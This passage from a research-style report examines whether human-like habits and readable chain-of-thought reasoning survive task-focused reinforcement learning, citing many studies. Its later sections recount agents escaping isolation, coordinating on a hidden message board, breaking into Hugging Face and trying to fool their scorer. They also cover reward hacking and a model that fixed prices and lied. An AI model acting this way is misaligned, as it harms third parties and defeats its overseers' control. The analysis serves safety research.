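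A follow-up, *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), again used 30 minutes of human driving, but with about 60 years of simulated experience, about a million times as much. The anchored agents still coordinated better with stand-ins for human drivers than unanchored ones did. Unanchored agents could be aggressive and drive through narrow gaps, while anchored agents waited for others to pass. A small amount of human data evidently still influenced behaviour after long training when the penalty was kept in place.

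### A language model as the reference policy

The method closest to a language-model reward is instructRL, from *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (Hu and Sadigh, 2023). A person writes an instruction in plain language. A language model takes the instruction and a description of the current situation, and scores how well each available action fits. These scores become a reference policy, and the agent learns the task while staying close to it.

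Hu and Sadigh tested instructRL on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other hints. Partners need conventions, such as whether a colour hint or a number hint means "play this card". Several conventions work about equally well, and ordinary self-play settles on one more or less arbitrarily. Given different instructions, instructRL produced agents that followed different conventions and still played well. People who knew the instruction coordinated better with the agent.

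The choice of convention doesn't affect the score, and here a language model's judgement was enough to determine it. The experiment doesn't show whether such a judgement would still guide behaviour if the task reward favoured something else, or how a reward based on the same judgements would compare with a reference policy.

### Losing human language

Unlike the driving and Go agents without an anchor, chatbots start with a human style. Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, studied what happened to that style during reinforcement learning. They trained pretrained language models on about 45,000 exchanges between people and earlier bots, with rewards based on cues in the conversations, such as laughter and positive sentiment.

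Without a KL penalty, the policies moved quickly and continuously away from the language model they started from. A bot rewarded for asking questions answered a greeting with a string of half-formed questions and used the maximum number of words every time. With the penalty, a bot produced plausible English, though it repeated itself.

This is closer to true dilution, because the bots started with human language and lost it. Starting from human language was not enough to preserve the style. But part of the loss was error rather than reward-seeking. The bots learned from a fixed set of conversations and could not try out new replies, so they could go on overrating untested ones. A bot that could talk to people during training might have learned that broken sentences earn little reward. It would have had less reason to give up the constant questions, which did earn reward.

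### Moving and fixed anchors

An anchor helps only if it stays fixed during later training. Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Freeze, Don't Clone*, studied simulated robots that first learn from recorded behaviour and then improve through practice. The anchor is a network called the behavioural prior, which learns which actions the recordings contain. Many methods keep training this network during practice. If the recordings are no longer available, it can train only on the agent's own data, so it comes to imitate whatever the agent has recently done.

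In most tests, performance collapsed when agents kept refitting the prior during practice. After a million steps, these agents succeeded 40% of the time on a task with cubes and 19% on one where a four-legged robot moves a ball, compared with 85% and 71% for agents that froze the prior at the start of practice. Varying the weight on the refitting from a tenth to ten times the default did not prevent the collapse. The refitted priors also became much less varied in the actions they produced. The same pattern appeared with 300 demonstrations by six human operators.

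Islam and colleagues measured task success, not human-likeness, but the mechanism is relevant to both. Refitting is an extreme version of resetting the reference policy, a practice that has helped language models keep improving. One likely reason the outcomes differ is that a reset copies a capable policy, while refitting relearns the prior from a small, narrow sample of recent experience. Both weaken the link to the original behaviour, and a higher coefficient can't restore that link because it only ties the agent more closely to its own recent behaviour.

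Freezing the prior is not enough on its own. It did not help when Islam and colleagues used a simple prior that could represent only one cluster of actions per situation. One of their methods also trains a separate policy and pulls it towards the frozen prior. Without that pull, the method's success fell to zero.

Another of their methods puts a firm limit on how much human-like style the task reward can remove. The frozen prior proposes K actions, and the agent carries out the one with the highest estimated value. If the prior proposes an action that isn't human-like 1% of the time, the agent can choose such an action at most 1 − 0.99^K of the time, which is about 8% for K = 8 and 28% for K = 32. (This calculation is original to this report.) The limit holds for each decision, regardless of the weight of the task reward or the length of training. However, the agent can still steer towards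 situations where the prior itself behaves oddly.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, impose a stricter limit. They cut recordings of people operating a simulated robot hand into short segments and compress these into a fixed set of movements. The agent learns which movement to choose, and a second network adapts it to the situation. A stronger task reward can change the order of the movements, but it can't change the set the agent chooses from.

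Guo and colleagues report that their agents succeed more often and move more like humans on tasks such as opening a door and hammering a nail. Human judges struggled to tell these agents from people but easily recognised ordinary agents as machines. The higher success doesn't show that human movements are best for the task, because choosing from a short menu also makes learning easier. An ordinary agent with much more training might find faster movements that no person would make.

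### What human-likeness costs

Conventions were the habits that agents could keep with the least loss of task reward. In Hanabi, choosing one convention over another lowered the score little or not at all. In Diplomacy and driving, familiar behaviour helped when the other players or drivers were people or imitations of them. The task advantage of abandoning that behaviour, Δ, is negative among people and about zero in self-play, where the agent trains with copies of itself. Whether such a habit survives training therefore depends partly on who else is in the training environment.

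In chess and Go, agents could match people's moves up to a point without playing worse. Past that point, each further gain in strength required moves that people would not choose. The small loss of success in driving also reflects this tradeoff, although some of it may come from flaws in the imitation policy, which often drove off the road.

Economy of movement is the clearest example of a human habit that had to be rewarded explicitly. In *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation*, Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025) trained a goalkeeper for a commercial football game. Human goalkeepers save their energy, but the agent never tires and can stop more shots by moving constantly. The researchers therefore added penalties for unnecessary movement and a reward for staying near the middle line. The finished goalkeeper saved 54% of an experienced player's shots, against 48%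 for the game's hand-written one, and experts found it more human-like. The comparison doesn't show how much the penalties reduced its saves.

A language-model reward could preserve habits like this in the same way, if the model detects the movement and scores it low enough to outweigh the extra saves. It may be less able to preserve conventions, even though following them sacrifices almost no task reward. If the model rates two equally good conventions the same, neither reward favours the human one, and the choice is left to chance. Imitating people selects the human convention without anyone having to describe it, whereas instructRL needed a person to write it down.

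## Readable reasoning as a test of style under long task training

The chatbots of Jaques and colleagues lost ordinary English during training on recorded conversations. Language models trained to solve mathematics and programming problems provide a much larger test of whether ordinary language survives. Such a model writes out its working before answering, in a chain of thought that can run to thousands of words. This working starts out as fairly ordinary prose because the model learned to write from human text. Developers then train the model for thousands of steps on a reward that depends mainly on the final answer. The ordinary prose may be free behaviour, or it may be contested because another way of writing produces more correct answers.

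### DeepSeek's two models

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models that DeepSeek trained from the same pretrained base. The reward for DeepSeek-R1-Zero gave equal weight to a correct answer and to putting the working between the required markers. It did not depend on the wording. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's success rate on AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its working grew much longer, but it was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. DeepSeek used a KL penalty, but the penalty could do little to preserve style because its weight, β, was 0.001 and DeepSeek replaced the reference policy every 400 steps.

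DeepSeek gives no readability score from before training, so R1-Zero alone doesn't prove dilution. Some of the language mixing may have come from the base model, which was trained on text in both languages.

For the other model, DeepSeek-R1, the company took two steps to make the working more readable. It first prepared thousands of worked examples to train on. Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's working in a natural, conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. R1 consequently tends to write "I", where R1-Zero preferred "we" or no pronoun. DeepSeek then added a language-consistency reward during reinforcement learning:

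language-consistency reward = (words in the target language) / (all words in the chain of thought).

DeepSeek tested this reward by training a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. Language consistency gradually declined during training without the reward but stayed stable with it. Mathematics performance was about the same in both cases, and programming performance was slightly lower with the reward.

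DeepSeek's experiment is the closest large-scale counterpart to the two added rewards in *Motif*. It rewarded one policy both for its answers and for a style that people prefer. DeepSeek also recorded this style throughout training, which *Motif* did not. However, DeepSeek only compared training with and without the style reward, and did not gradually increase the weight of the task reward.

The language-consistency reward also differs from a language model's judgement of events. It only counts words, so fluent nonsense in the right language gets the full reward. It applies to how the model being trained writes, not to what it does. Unlike the reward in *Motif*, it doesn't fade with repetition, and the model already uses human language when training starts, so its style is probably easier to preserve than a NetHack agent's habits.

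R1's training also included a reward more like the one in *Motif*, derived from a language model's comparisons of 66,000 pairs of answers to general questions. DeepSeek used rewards of this kind only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use risked reward hacking. In one run, the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. The added reward harmed task performance, which is the reverse of dilution. A designer who uses a learned judge to protect style may therefore be unable to use it throughout a long run.

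### Language over the course of training

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) reports the before-and-after measurements that are missing for R1-Zero. The paper translates GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, into five languages and trains three small models on each translation, rewarding correct answers. The table gives the share of words in the question's language before and after training.

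| Language | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | OLMo-2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 95.5% → 94.1% | 92.3% → 92.9% | 75.8% → 0.3% |
| Japanese | 97.0% → 96.4% | 96.5% → 95.8% | 86.2% → 2.3% |
| Korean | 90.5% → 82.4% | 96.7% → 94.3% | 93.7% → 14.3% |
| Thai | 94.2% → 84.1% | 87.2% → 8.3% | 81.7% → 1.4% |
| Ukrainian | 82.9% → 0.3% | 98.8% → 99.3% | 75.8% → 0.3% |

In seven of the 15 runs, the model switched mostly to English. Accuracy rose by 17 to 45 percentage points in those runs and by 1 to 16 points in the other eight. This is the pattern to expect from contested behaviour, since a model that reasons much better in English has more task reward to gain by switching. OLMo, which learned mostly from English text, switched every time. (It also started with very low scores, so it had more room to improve.)

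The switch can be abrupt. Llama's Ukrainian all but disappeared between about steps 100 and 250, and its accuracy jumped over the same period.

In one comparison, doubling the training length barely changed how much Korean Qwen used, but adding harder problems, which increased the advantage of English, nearly eliminated it. After training on Korean problems, 94.3% of Qwen's words on the GSM8K test were Korean at 1,000 steps and 94.0% at 2,000. When the researchers added harder problems to the training set, the share at 2,000 steps was 14.5%. Accuracy on MATH500, a more difficult test, was 46.7% with the harder problems and 27.1% without them. Even 2,000 steps is short compared with R1-Zero's training, though.

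The amount of exploration also affected the switch to English. When the researchers lowered the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, from 1.0 to 0.8 during training, Llama kept 81.2% of its words in Ukrainian. Its accuracy rose from 53.8% to 65.6%, compared with 70.9% for the run that switched to English, so it made about two-thirds of that run's gain while staying mostly in Ukrainian. The model probably tried English too rarely to learn that it earned more reward, so a longer run might still lead it to switch.

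*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through training and tested it on English problems.

| Training step | Responses that mix languages | Average score, mixed | Average score, one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.438 | 0.281 |
| 400 | 65.6% | 0.524 | 0.386 |
| 600 | 57.8% | 0.662 | 0.407 |
| 800 | 73.4% | 0.681 | 0.441 |
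| 1,200 | 85.9% | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.688 | – |
| 2,400 | 100% | 0.688 | – |

Up to step 800, mixed responses earned more reward, so training made them more common. At step 1,200 they scored lower, yet mixing continued to spread. The percentages suggest a sample of 64 responses per checkpoint. If so, the score of 0.611 comes from only nine responses, and the reversal may be due to chance. A single switch is enough for a response to count as mixed, so the 100% rate may overstate the extent of mixing.

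Larger models switched languages mostly when the question was in Chinese. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, mixed languages on 77.4% of Chinese problems but only 0.6% of English ones. The pretrained model from the same family mixed them on 14.8% of Chinese problems, and the version trained to follow instructions and suit human preferences did so on 8.8%. A later QwQ model did so on 29.2%, so more recent reasoning models don't necessarily mix languages more.

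### How much style a language reward protects

Putting these figures into the threshold for two added rewards gives a rough idea of how strong a language-consistency reward must be. (The calculations are original to this report.) For the Llama model trained on Ukrainian, switching to English would lower the consistency reward by about 0.81 and raise accuracy by about 5.3 points, or 0.053 of task reward. The switch raises the total reward only if the task reward has more than about 15 times the weight of the consistency reward. DeepSeek weighted the two equally, and with those weights a complete switch would greatly reduce the total. When the researchers gave Llama a consistency reward of this kind, it almost entirely prevented the switch, though accuracy rose less.

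Occasional foreign words are much harder to remove. On Chinese problems, about 4.3% of QwQ-32B-Preview's tokens were in another language, which would lower the consistency reward by only 0.043. When Li and colleagues blocked every non-Chinese word, accuracy on MATH500 fell by 5.6 points, which would lower the task reward by 0.056. If the two rewards had equal weight, mixing languages would still earn slightly more total reward. The true advantage is probably smaller, because the model had never been trained to work in Chinese alone.

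R1's behaviour fits this calculation. In tests by Li and colleagues, it mixed languages on 27.1% of Chinese problems, but only 0.38% of its text was in another language. R1-Zero mixed languages on 10.9% of the problems, with 0.82% of its text in another language, so the two measures rank the models in opposite orders. R1-Zero's lower share of mixed problems also conflicts with DeepSeek's account of the two models. Li and colleagues suggest that their test method, which always took the most probable next token, may explain the conflict.

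A reward averaged over a long text strongly discourages wholesale changes but barely discourages small ones. A language-model reward based on an overall impression would probably have the same weakness.

### Which finished models are readable

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind found very little unreadable reasoning. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate chains of thought for legibility on a scale from 0 to 4. Five models worked on difficult benchmarks, and their average scores, as a share of the maximum, were:

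| Model | Legibility |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.81% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.20% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.33% |

No chain of thought scored below 2. The judge took off points for repetitive or convoluted passages, and R1 occasionally switched to Chinese. All five models had been trained extensively on tasks, so such training evidently does not always make reasoning unreadable.

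However, the test covered only problems the models solved, and confused writing may be more common in failed attempts. An AI judge may also understand prose that a person would find hard to follow. Emmons and colleagues did not score the models before their reasoning training, so they could have missed a small decline.

Readable sentences can still leave out steps that a reader needs. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave partial chains of thought from 12 models to much weaker models and measured how often the weaker models could finish the problem. Across 84,396 chains, those from more accurate models tended to help somewhat less (the correlation between accuracy and helpfulness was −0.39). GPT-OSS 120B had the highest accuracy but ranked 11th for helpfulness, although Emmons and colleagues gave it a near-perfect legibility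 score.

The correlation is weak and has clear exceptions. Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the most accurate models, ranked first for helpfulness, and R1 ranked third. The 12 models also differ in size, developer and training data, so the correlation doesn't show that more task training makes reasoning less helpful.

Outsiders cannot easily check whether the most advanced commercial models have kept their style. Roytburg and colleagues left out GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash because outsiders can see only summaries of their reasoning, and a summary can read well even if the original does not. Developers can examine the original reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduces tests of how monitorability changes with more reinforcement learning, but these tests measure whether the reasoning reveals misbehaviour, not whether it is well written, and clumsy reasoning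 can still reveal misbehaviour.

### Whether the odd passages help

Some language mixing improves accuracy. Li and colleagues found that preventing it lowered accuracy on MATH500 by 5.6 points, and that a small network trained to predict which switches would help could raise accuracy by 2.92 points. But on problems from the Chinese college entrance examination, QwQ-32B-Preview did better when it had to stay in Chinese. It seems to have learned a general habit of switching to English, even where this makes its answers worse.

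The forum post *exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought* reports experiments on small models that had learned to imitate R1's reasoning. At a sampling temperature of 1.5, with a bonus for varied output, several runs produced more and more stray words, such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", while accuracy held steady or rose. The words appeared between passages of coherent reasoning and seemed to serve no purpose in it. At a temperature of 1.3, or without the bonus, the researchers saw little or none of this on the same problems.

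The same post cites a contrary result from Jose (2025), who removed the illegible parts from some of R1's chains of thought and had the model continue from the edited text. Accuracy fell a great deal. The illegible parts may have contained useful reasoning, but the edited text was also unlike anything the model would normally write, which could lower accuracy by itself. The post suggests a cleaner test: train one copy of a model on the original chains and another on the edited ones, then compare their accuracy.

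### Why the prose changes

Pressure for brevity may explain some missing steps in models' reasoning, as it does in people's shorthand, but it does not explain mixed languages or stray words very well. In the forum post's experiments, the researchers penalised responses for missing a target length. As the target fell, the model's reasoning shrank to about 180 tokens and its accuracy dropped from a peak of 80% to 47%, but the reasoning was still generally legible. With a fixed target of 50 tokens, the model mostly stopped doing useful reasoning and focused on hitting the target. The researchers found no good example of a compressed private language that worked. In a comment, another researcher described a penalty that pushed a model to write more and produced gibberish. R1-Zero's reasoning also became harder to read while it was growing longer.

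A more general explanation is that nobody rewards the model for being understood. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that in earlier methods nearly all the training pressure came from text that people wrote or judged, and that rewards for outcomes don't apply this pressure. A finding from *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) supports this argument. Models mix languages in their reasoning, but they tend to write the answer, which is the part that training usually rewards, in the language of the question. Still, the lack of a reward for being understood only allows the prose to change, and something else has to push it in a particular direction.

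For language mixing, that push often comes from the task. Models mix languages more on harder problems, where a better choice of language is more likely to affect the answer. The stray words look more like drift that doesn't affect the reward. The forum post also reports experiments with a negative β, which rewards a model for departing from its reference policy. Many of these models wrote coherent reasoning, reached the right answer and then added long strings of repeated symbols. At a low sampling temperature, some models stayed fully legible despite the same incentive. This kind of drift seems to require both an output that the task does not penalise and enough randomness for the model to find it.

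Starting data determines much of what training can amplify. DeepSeek reports that a set of reflective words, including "wait", "however" and "mistake", became five to seven times as frequent during R1-Zero's training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and rose sharply after step 8,000. Part of the increase may be due to longer responses, because DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200.

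*Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) traced the word "wait" through the training of several models. When the base model did not use the word, reinforcement learning on answers did not introduce it, even as accuracy rose. Models picked it up from earlier training on suitable text or worked reasoning. When a model already used the word, its frequency and form changed depending on the training recipe. A reflective manner can therefore become more common under task training without being necessary for better answers, and two models with the same task reward can end up writing quite differently because of their earlier training.

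## More capable agents: arguments and observations

Most of the agents in these experiments were small, and some had barely learned their tasks. More capable agents might lose their human-like habits sooner or keep them more easily. The evidence does not fully support the arguments for either possibility. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and the incident produced an unusually detailed record of frontier agents. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

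### The case that capability increases dilution

A stronger agent finds more ways to earn task reward, and some of them will have a large task advantage, Δ, over the human-like option. The hallucination trick in NetHack, an example of misalignment by composition, became available only once an agent could survive for thousands of turns.

How quickly the best option improves as an agent compares more of them depends on the task. Suppose an agent goes from comparing 1,000 options to 100,000. If the values of the options follow a bell curve, the best one rises from about 3.2 to 4.4 standard deviations above the average, a gain of about a third. If the values have a heavy tail, so that options ten times as valuable are only a hundred times as rare, the best one becomes about ten times as valuable. These figures are an original calculation. A game with an unlimited source of points may resemble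 the heavy-tailed case, but a reward for correct answers doesn't, because no answer can earn more than 1.

The argument also assumes that task training will take a growing share of computing power, which would remove habits that survive only because training is unfinished. AI 2027, the scenario cited by a commenter on the essay by Marks and colleagues, predicts that such training will distort the assistant's existing character. Outsiders can't easily check how large the share already is. For example, OpenAI removed from METR's report some context about how it trained the main model in the July incident.

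Computing power is also an imperfect measure of how much pressure training puts on style. Reinforcement learning uses much of it to generate attempts, so it may change a network less than pretraining with the same amount of computing power would.

The last premise is that a fixed weight on conduct eventually becomes too small. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) analyse an agent that must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In one version, the agent scores the two actions with fixed weights, and a logistic function converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose that the log-odds of breaking the rule equal the task's score minus the score for following the rule, and that following the rule scores 5. The agent then breaks the rule about 2% of the time when the task scores 1, half the time when it scores 5, and 99% of the time when it scores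 10. As the task's score rises, the probability of breaking the rule approaches one, even in situations where people never reward breaking it.

A fixed KL penalty has the same weakness, because the best policy under it also depends on Δ through a logistic function. Cohen and colleagues add that an agent can sometimes abandon human behaviour permanently while incurring only one small penalty.

If this argument is right, making agents more capable while α1 and β stay fixed should remove contested habits, starting with those that reduce task reward the most. Free behaviour should mostly survive. The argument fails where Δ stops growing, for example because the reward has a ceiling, or where designers raise α1 and β in step with Δ.

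### The case that capability preserves style

A capable agent can often complete its task while behaving well. For example, if an agent passes 20% of its tests honestly and could pass 60% by cheating, cheating has a task advantage of 0.4. If the agent improves until it passes 90% honestly and could pass 95% by cheating, the advantage falls to 0.05, which a modest language-model reward for honesty can outweigh.

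However, this depends on the tasks staying the same. Developers tend to give better agents harder problems, which widens the gap again. An impossible task is the extreme case, because honest work earns nothing however capable the agent is. If 35% of the tasks are impossible and cheating still succeeds 95% of the time, the improved agent's average advantage is about 0.37, almost what it was before the agent improved. (The success rates are invented, but the share of impossible tasks is realistic for the benchmark in the July incident.)

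Better language models should also make better judges. In the text adventure games, fines reduced misdeeds much more when the flags were perfect than when a small language model supplied them. A judge that recognises more misconduct leaves the agent fewer ways to gain reward from misconduct without being fined. But a better judge doesn't change the size of the fine, so a large enough Δ can still outweigh the fine, and a more capable agent may be better at deceiving the judge.

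Marks and colleagues give a different reason to expect human-like style to last. According to their persona selection model, a network learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, including real and fictional people and AI systems. Post-training then refines one of them, the assistant. Each training example is evidence that the assistant is the sort of character who would act that way.

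This explains some otherwise odd results. Researchers trained models to write insecure code in answer to simple programming requests, and the models then expressed a wish to harm people. When the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, training on the same answers no longer had this effect, because writing insecure code on request suggests an obedient character rather than a malicious one.

Studies of the networks' internal activity also suggest that post-training reuses existing patterns. Marks and colleagues cite one that compared models before and after post-training and found that fewer than 1% of their features, or recurring patterns of activity, were specific to the post-trained model. Another found that the pretrained model already has a pattern separating the assistant from other characters. Marks and colleagues caution that current methods may detect reused patterns more easily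 than new ones.

Post-training seems to change more than the text a model writes as the assistant. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message about a coin flip that would decide the assistant's next task. It wrote "heads", which led to a task the assistant preferred, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants of the test, the pretrained model showed no such preference. Marks and colleagues also expect that human-like characters could explain less of models' behaviour if developers trained them for work that no such character fits, such as directly operating hundreds of factories.

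In a shorter version of the essay, Marks and colleagues say they wouldn't know how to train an assistant that isn't human-like. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a partial counterexample, since its written reasoning mixed languages and was hard to read. It may not count if the model doesn't treat that reasoning as something the assistant says, a possibility Marks and colleagues leave open.

A human-like character can be a bad one. Training that rewards cheating provides evidence for a character that cheats. Marks and colleagues mention a simulated business in which Claude Opus 4.6, asked to maximise profits, fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations, both of which people also do.

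The persona selection model therefore predicts that heavy task training will produce agents that behave like recognisable types of people, and that losing one good habit will weaken related ones, even those that don't reduce task reward. The argument from capability predicts that each habit disappears only when it reduces task reward too much. To test which is right, researchers could train an agent to give up one habit that lowers its reward, then check whether related habits that don't affect reward also weaken. Because drift could also weaken them, the test would need a comparison agent given the same amount of training but no reward for giving up the habit.

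### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a computer security benchmark. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string as proof. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to break into this way.

OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal system. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

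About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released publicly. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and adds that the models were running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI trained the research model for persistence and collaboration between agents, among other capabilities, according to a passage from its technical report quoted by CyberScoop.

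Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning.

METR found that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden strings without using the specified weakness. They expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject strings they had obtained improperly, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. As METR understands it, OpenAI's version of the benchmark made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the strings.

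METR had AI agents classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The classifiers found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 in helping the other agents. An agent could have several reasons, and METR did not check the classifications in detail.

Ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part. One agent recognised malicious activity and decided not to join in. Another continued the attack but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the others whether it should email a researcher for access to a dataset, and dropped the idea when one objected that this would be social engineering. The agent that objected seems to have also found the Hugging Face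 credentials used in the attack, since METR gives both the same name, so it apparently objected to deceiving a person but not to breaking into a company's computers.

The agents were much more considerate towards one another. Some near the end of their budgets ran experiments that could ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the others. One agent hesitated to run an experiment it had promised, then appears to have decided to go ahead, partly out of fairness. Agents apologised for false alarms, handed over their notes before they finished, and agreed on rules for using shared equipment. METR noticed no free-riding. But in its search, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human to what was happening, and none of them did.

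The transcripts also show a frontier model's unedited reasoning, which outsiders rarely see. The published extracts are mostly in clipped English, with outbursts such as "OH MY GOD!" when an agent found the message board. The individual words are easy to read, but METR often found the reasoning hard to interpret without a lot of context. OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30 extracts word for word, so they may not be typical.

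### How far the incident supports either argument

The incident fits both arguments fairly well. Many agents had tasks on which honest work would earn no reward, and they worked hard to get the reward in other ways, as the argument from capability predicts. They also behaved much like a group of people who have talked themselves into something. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task's intended scope, then continued, reasoning that the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

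The help that agents gave one another might have come from human characters learned in pretraining. It might also have come from task training, since an OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate in some training settings. If that training rewarded collaboration, an agent could help another at its own expense because collaborating had earned reward before. Knowing the training rewards would help to separate these explanations, but they are not public, and METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

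According to the forum post *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, OpenAI identified four patterns of misalignment behind the incident, including reward hacking and persistence on tasks that seemed impossible. In its technical report, OpenAI adds that persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment. This supports the view that training for results can weaken restraint. However, it is a developer's interpretation of one incident, and OpenAI would need a comparison run to test it. The same model with less task training might also have attacked Hugging Face, or it might have lacked the skill to do so.

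The sample is also far from random, because METR studied only agents that had used the message board, a small fraction of those that OpenAI started. An agent that tried an impossible task, gave up and reported this honestly would probably not appear in the data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. These incidents suggest that the problem is not unique to OpenAI, but a list of them doesn't give a rate of misconduct or show whether it rises with capability. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in more depth, which would help establish both the rate and whether it rises with capability.

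The evidence of restraint and kindness needs particular caution. METR could not read all the transcripts, so it used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to find and summarise examples. The copies often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, and METR worries that this made the agents' reasoning look better than it was.

Human-like conduct helped make the attack effective. Loyalty, promise-keeping and a division of labour let the agents do things that METR believes none could have done alone. A general score for human-likeness might have rated them highly, but for safety it matters more whether particular habits survive, such as staying within the limits of a task or telling someone when the task can't be done.

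### What different responses would preserve

Designers can respond by raising α1 as agents become more capable. This can preserve contested habits as long as the language model recognises them and α1 keeps pace with Δ. But designers often learn how large Δ has become only after the agent has changed its behaviour. In the companion example, the language-model reward needed ten times as much weight once the agent found a 200-point use for the kill. A larger α1 also increases the gain from fooling the judge, the risk that led DeepSeek to use its learned rewards only briefly.

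Hard constraints hold regardless of Δ, but only for actions that designers can name in advance and block. In the July incident, agents had instructions to use only the specified weakness, and OpenAI tried to isolate them, but neither measure stopped them. Brennan and colleagues treat a prohibition as the limiting case of an ever stronger prior belief, where later experience can't overturn it. A prohibition is therefore suitable where a single violation could end a deployment, but harmful where it turns out to be mistaken. It does little for everyday manner, because nobody can list every courteous or sensible way of doing a task.

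Continuing to train a model on conduct that people judge could preserve more of its human-like behaviour. Brennan and colleagues call this process socialization. Their learning agent counts how often its environment has rewarded the task and how often it has rewarded good conduct in each kind of situation, and adjusts its choices to match. They show that, if the agent remembers everything, the number of task-only experiences needed to reverse its socialization is proportional to the amount of its earlier social experience.

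A simple version of the model shows what this protection is worth. Suppose an agent has had 1,000 experiences in which only good conduct earned a reward, and then enters training that rewards only the task. It starts with one imaginary experience of each kind, and its probability of breaking the rule is the share of its experiences that rewarded the task. The last column is for an agent that remembers only its latest 200 experiences. (The figures are an original calculation.)

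| Task-only experiences | Violations, full memory | Violations, memory of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 5.4% |
| 100 | 9.2% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 99.5% |

With full memory, 1,000 task-only experiences make violations as common as good conduct, but only ten are enough to make them about eleven times as frequent as before. Brennan and colleagues also warn, in general terms, that violations can appear well before an agent's usual disposition changes. Replaying earlier examples during later training, as some developers do, works like a longer memory.

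Unlike most trained agents, the learner that Brennan and colleagues model is a population of copies that all face the same conditions, and only copies that take the rewarded action reproduce. If the environment rewards the task 80% of the time and conduct 20% of the time, the population grows fastest when its choices match those proportions. A copy that follows this mixture earns a reward only 68% of the time, against 80% for one that always chooses the task. But if every copy always chose the task, the population would die out the first time the environment rewarded conduct.

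Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises average reward, so in this example it would teach the agent to choose the task every time. Adding some human-judged episodes to task training will therefore preserve a habit only if the agent can tell which situations call for it, or if those episodes carry enough reward to change which choice has the higher average. Brennan and colleagues also ran experiments with small neural networks, in which the training target and the retention of experience seemed to matter. They don't claim that the same mechanisms govern deployed language models.

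Developers could also start earlier, in pretraining. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short moral reflections, written in the voice of the intended assistant, into about 10% of pretraining documents. They compared models trained on these reflections throughout pretraining with models trained on the same reflections only at the end. In unfamiliar moral dilemmas, the models exposed throughout chose risky actions less often. The difference was about 4 percentage points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 19 points for one with 3 billion, which also trained on five times as much text. Late exposure worked at least as well for resisting attempts to make the model misbehave.

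This is encouraging for values that developers want to make part of the assistant's character. If scale alone weakened these values, one would expect the lead to shrink, but it grew. However, Minder and colleagues post-trained the models in these comparisons only to imitate example answers, so they didn't test whether the early values would survive reinforcement learning on a task that rewarded breaking them.

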